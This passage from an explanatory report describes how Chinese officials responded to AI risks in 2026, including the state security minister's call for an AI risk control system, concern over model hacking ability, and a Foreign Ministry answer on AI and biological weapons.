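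Two weeks later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). An Agence France-Presse report in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, says policymakers had concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the newest models changed how they saw the dangers. It mentions a small team in California that said it had used AI to build a worm able to compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app.

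Officials have been less forthcoming about biological weapons. At a Foreign Ministry briefing on 15 September, a reporter asked how China assesses the risk that someone will use AI to make them. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve, and pointed to the new version of the Framework. In Yicai's report, *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026), he promised to prevent abuse in general but didn't mention biological weapons.
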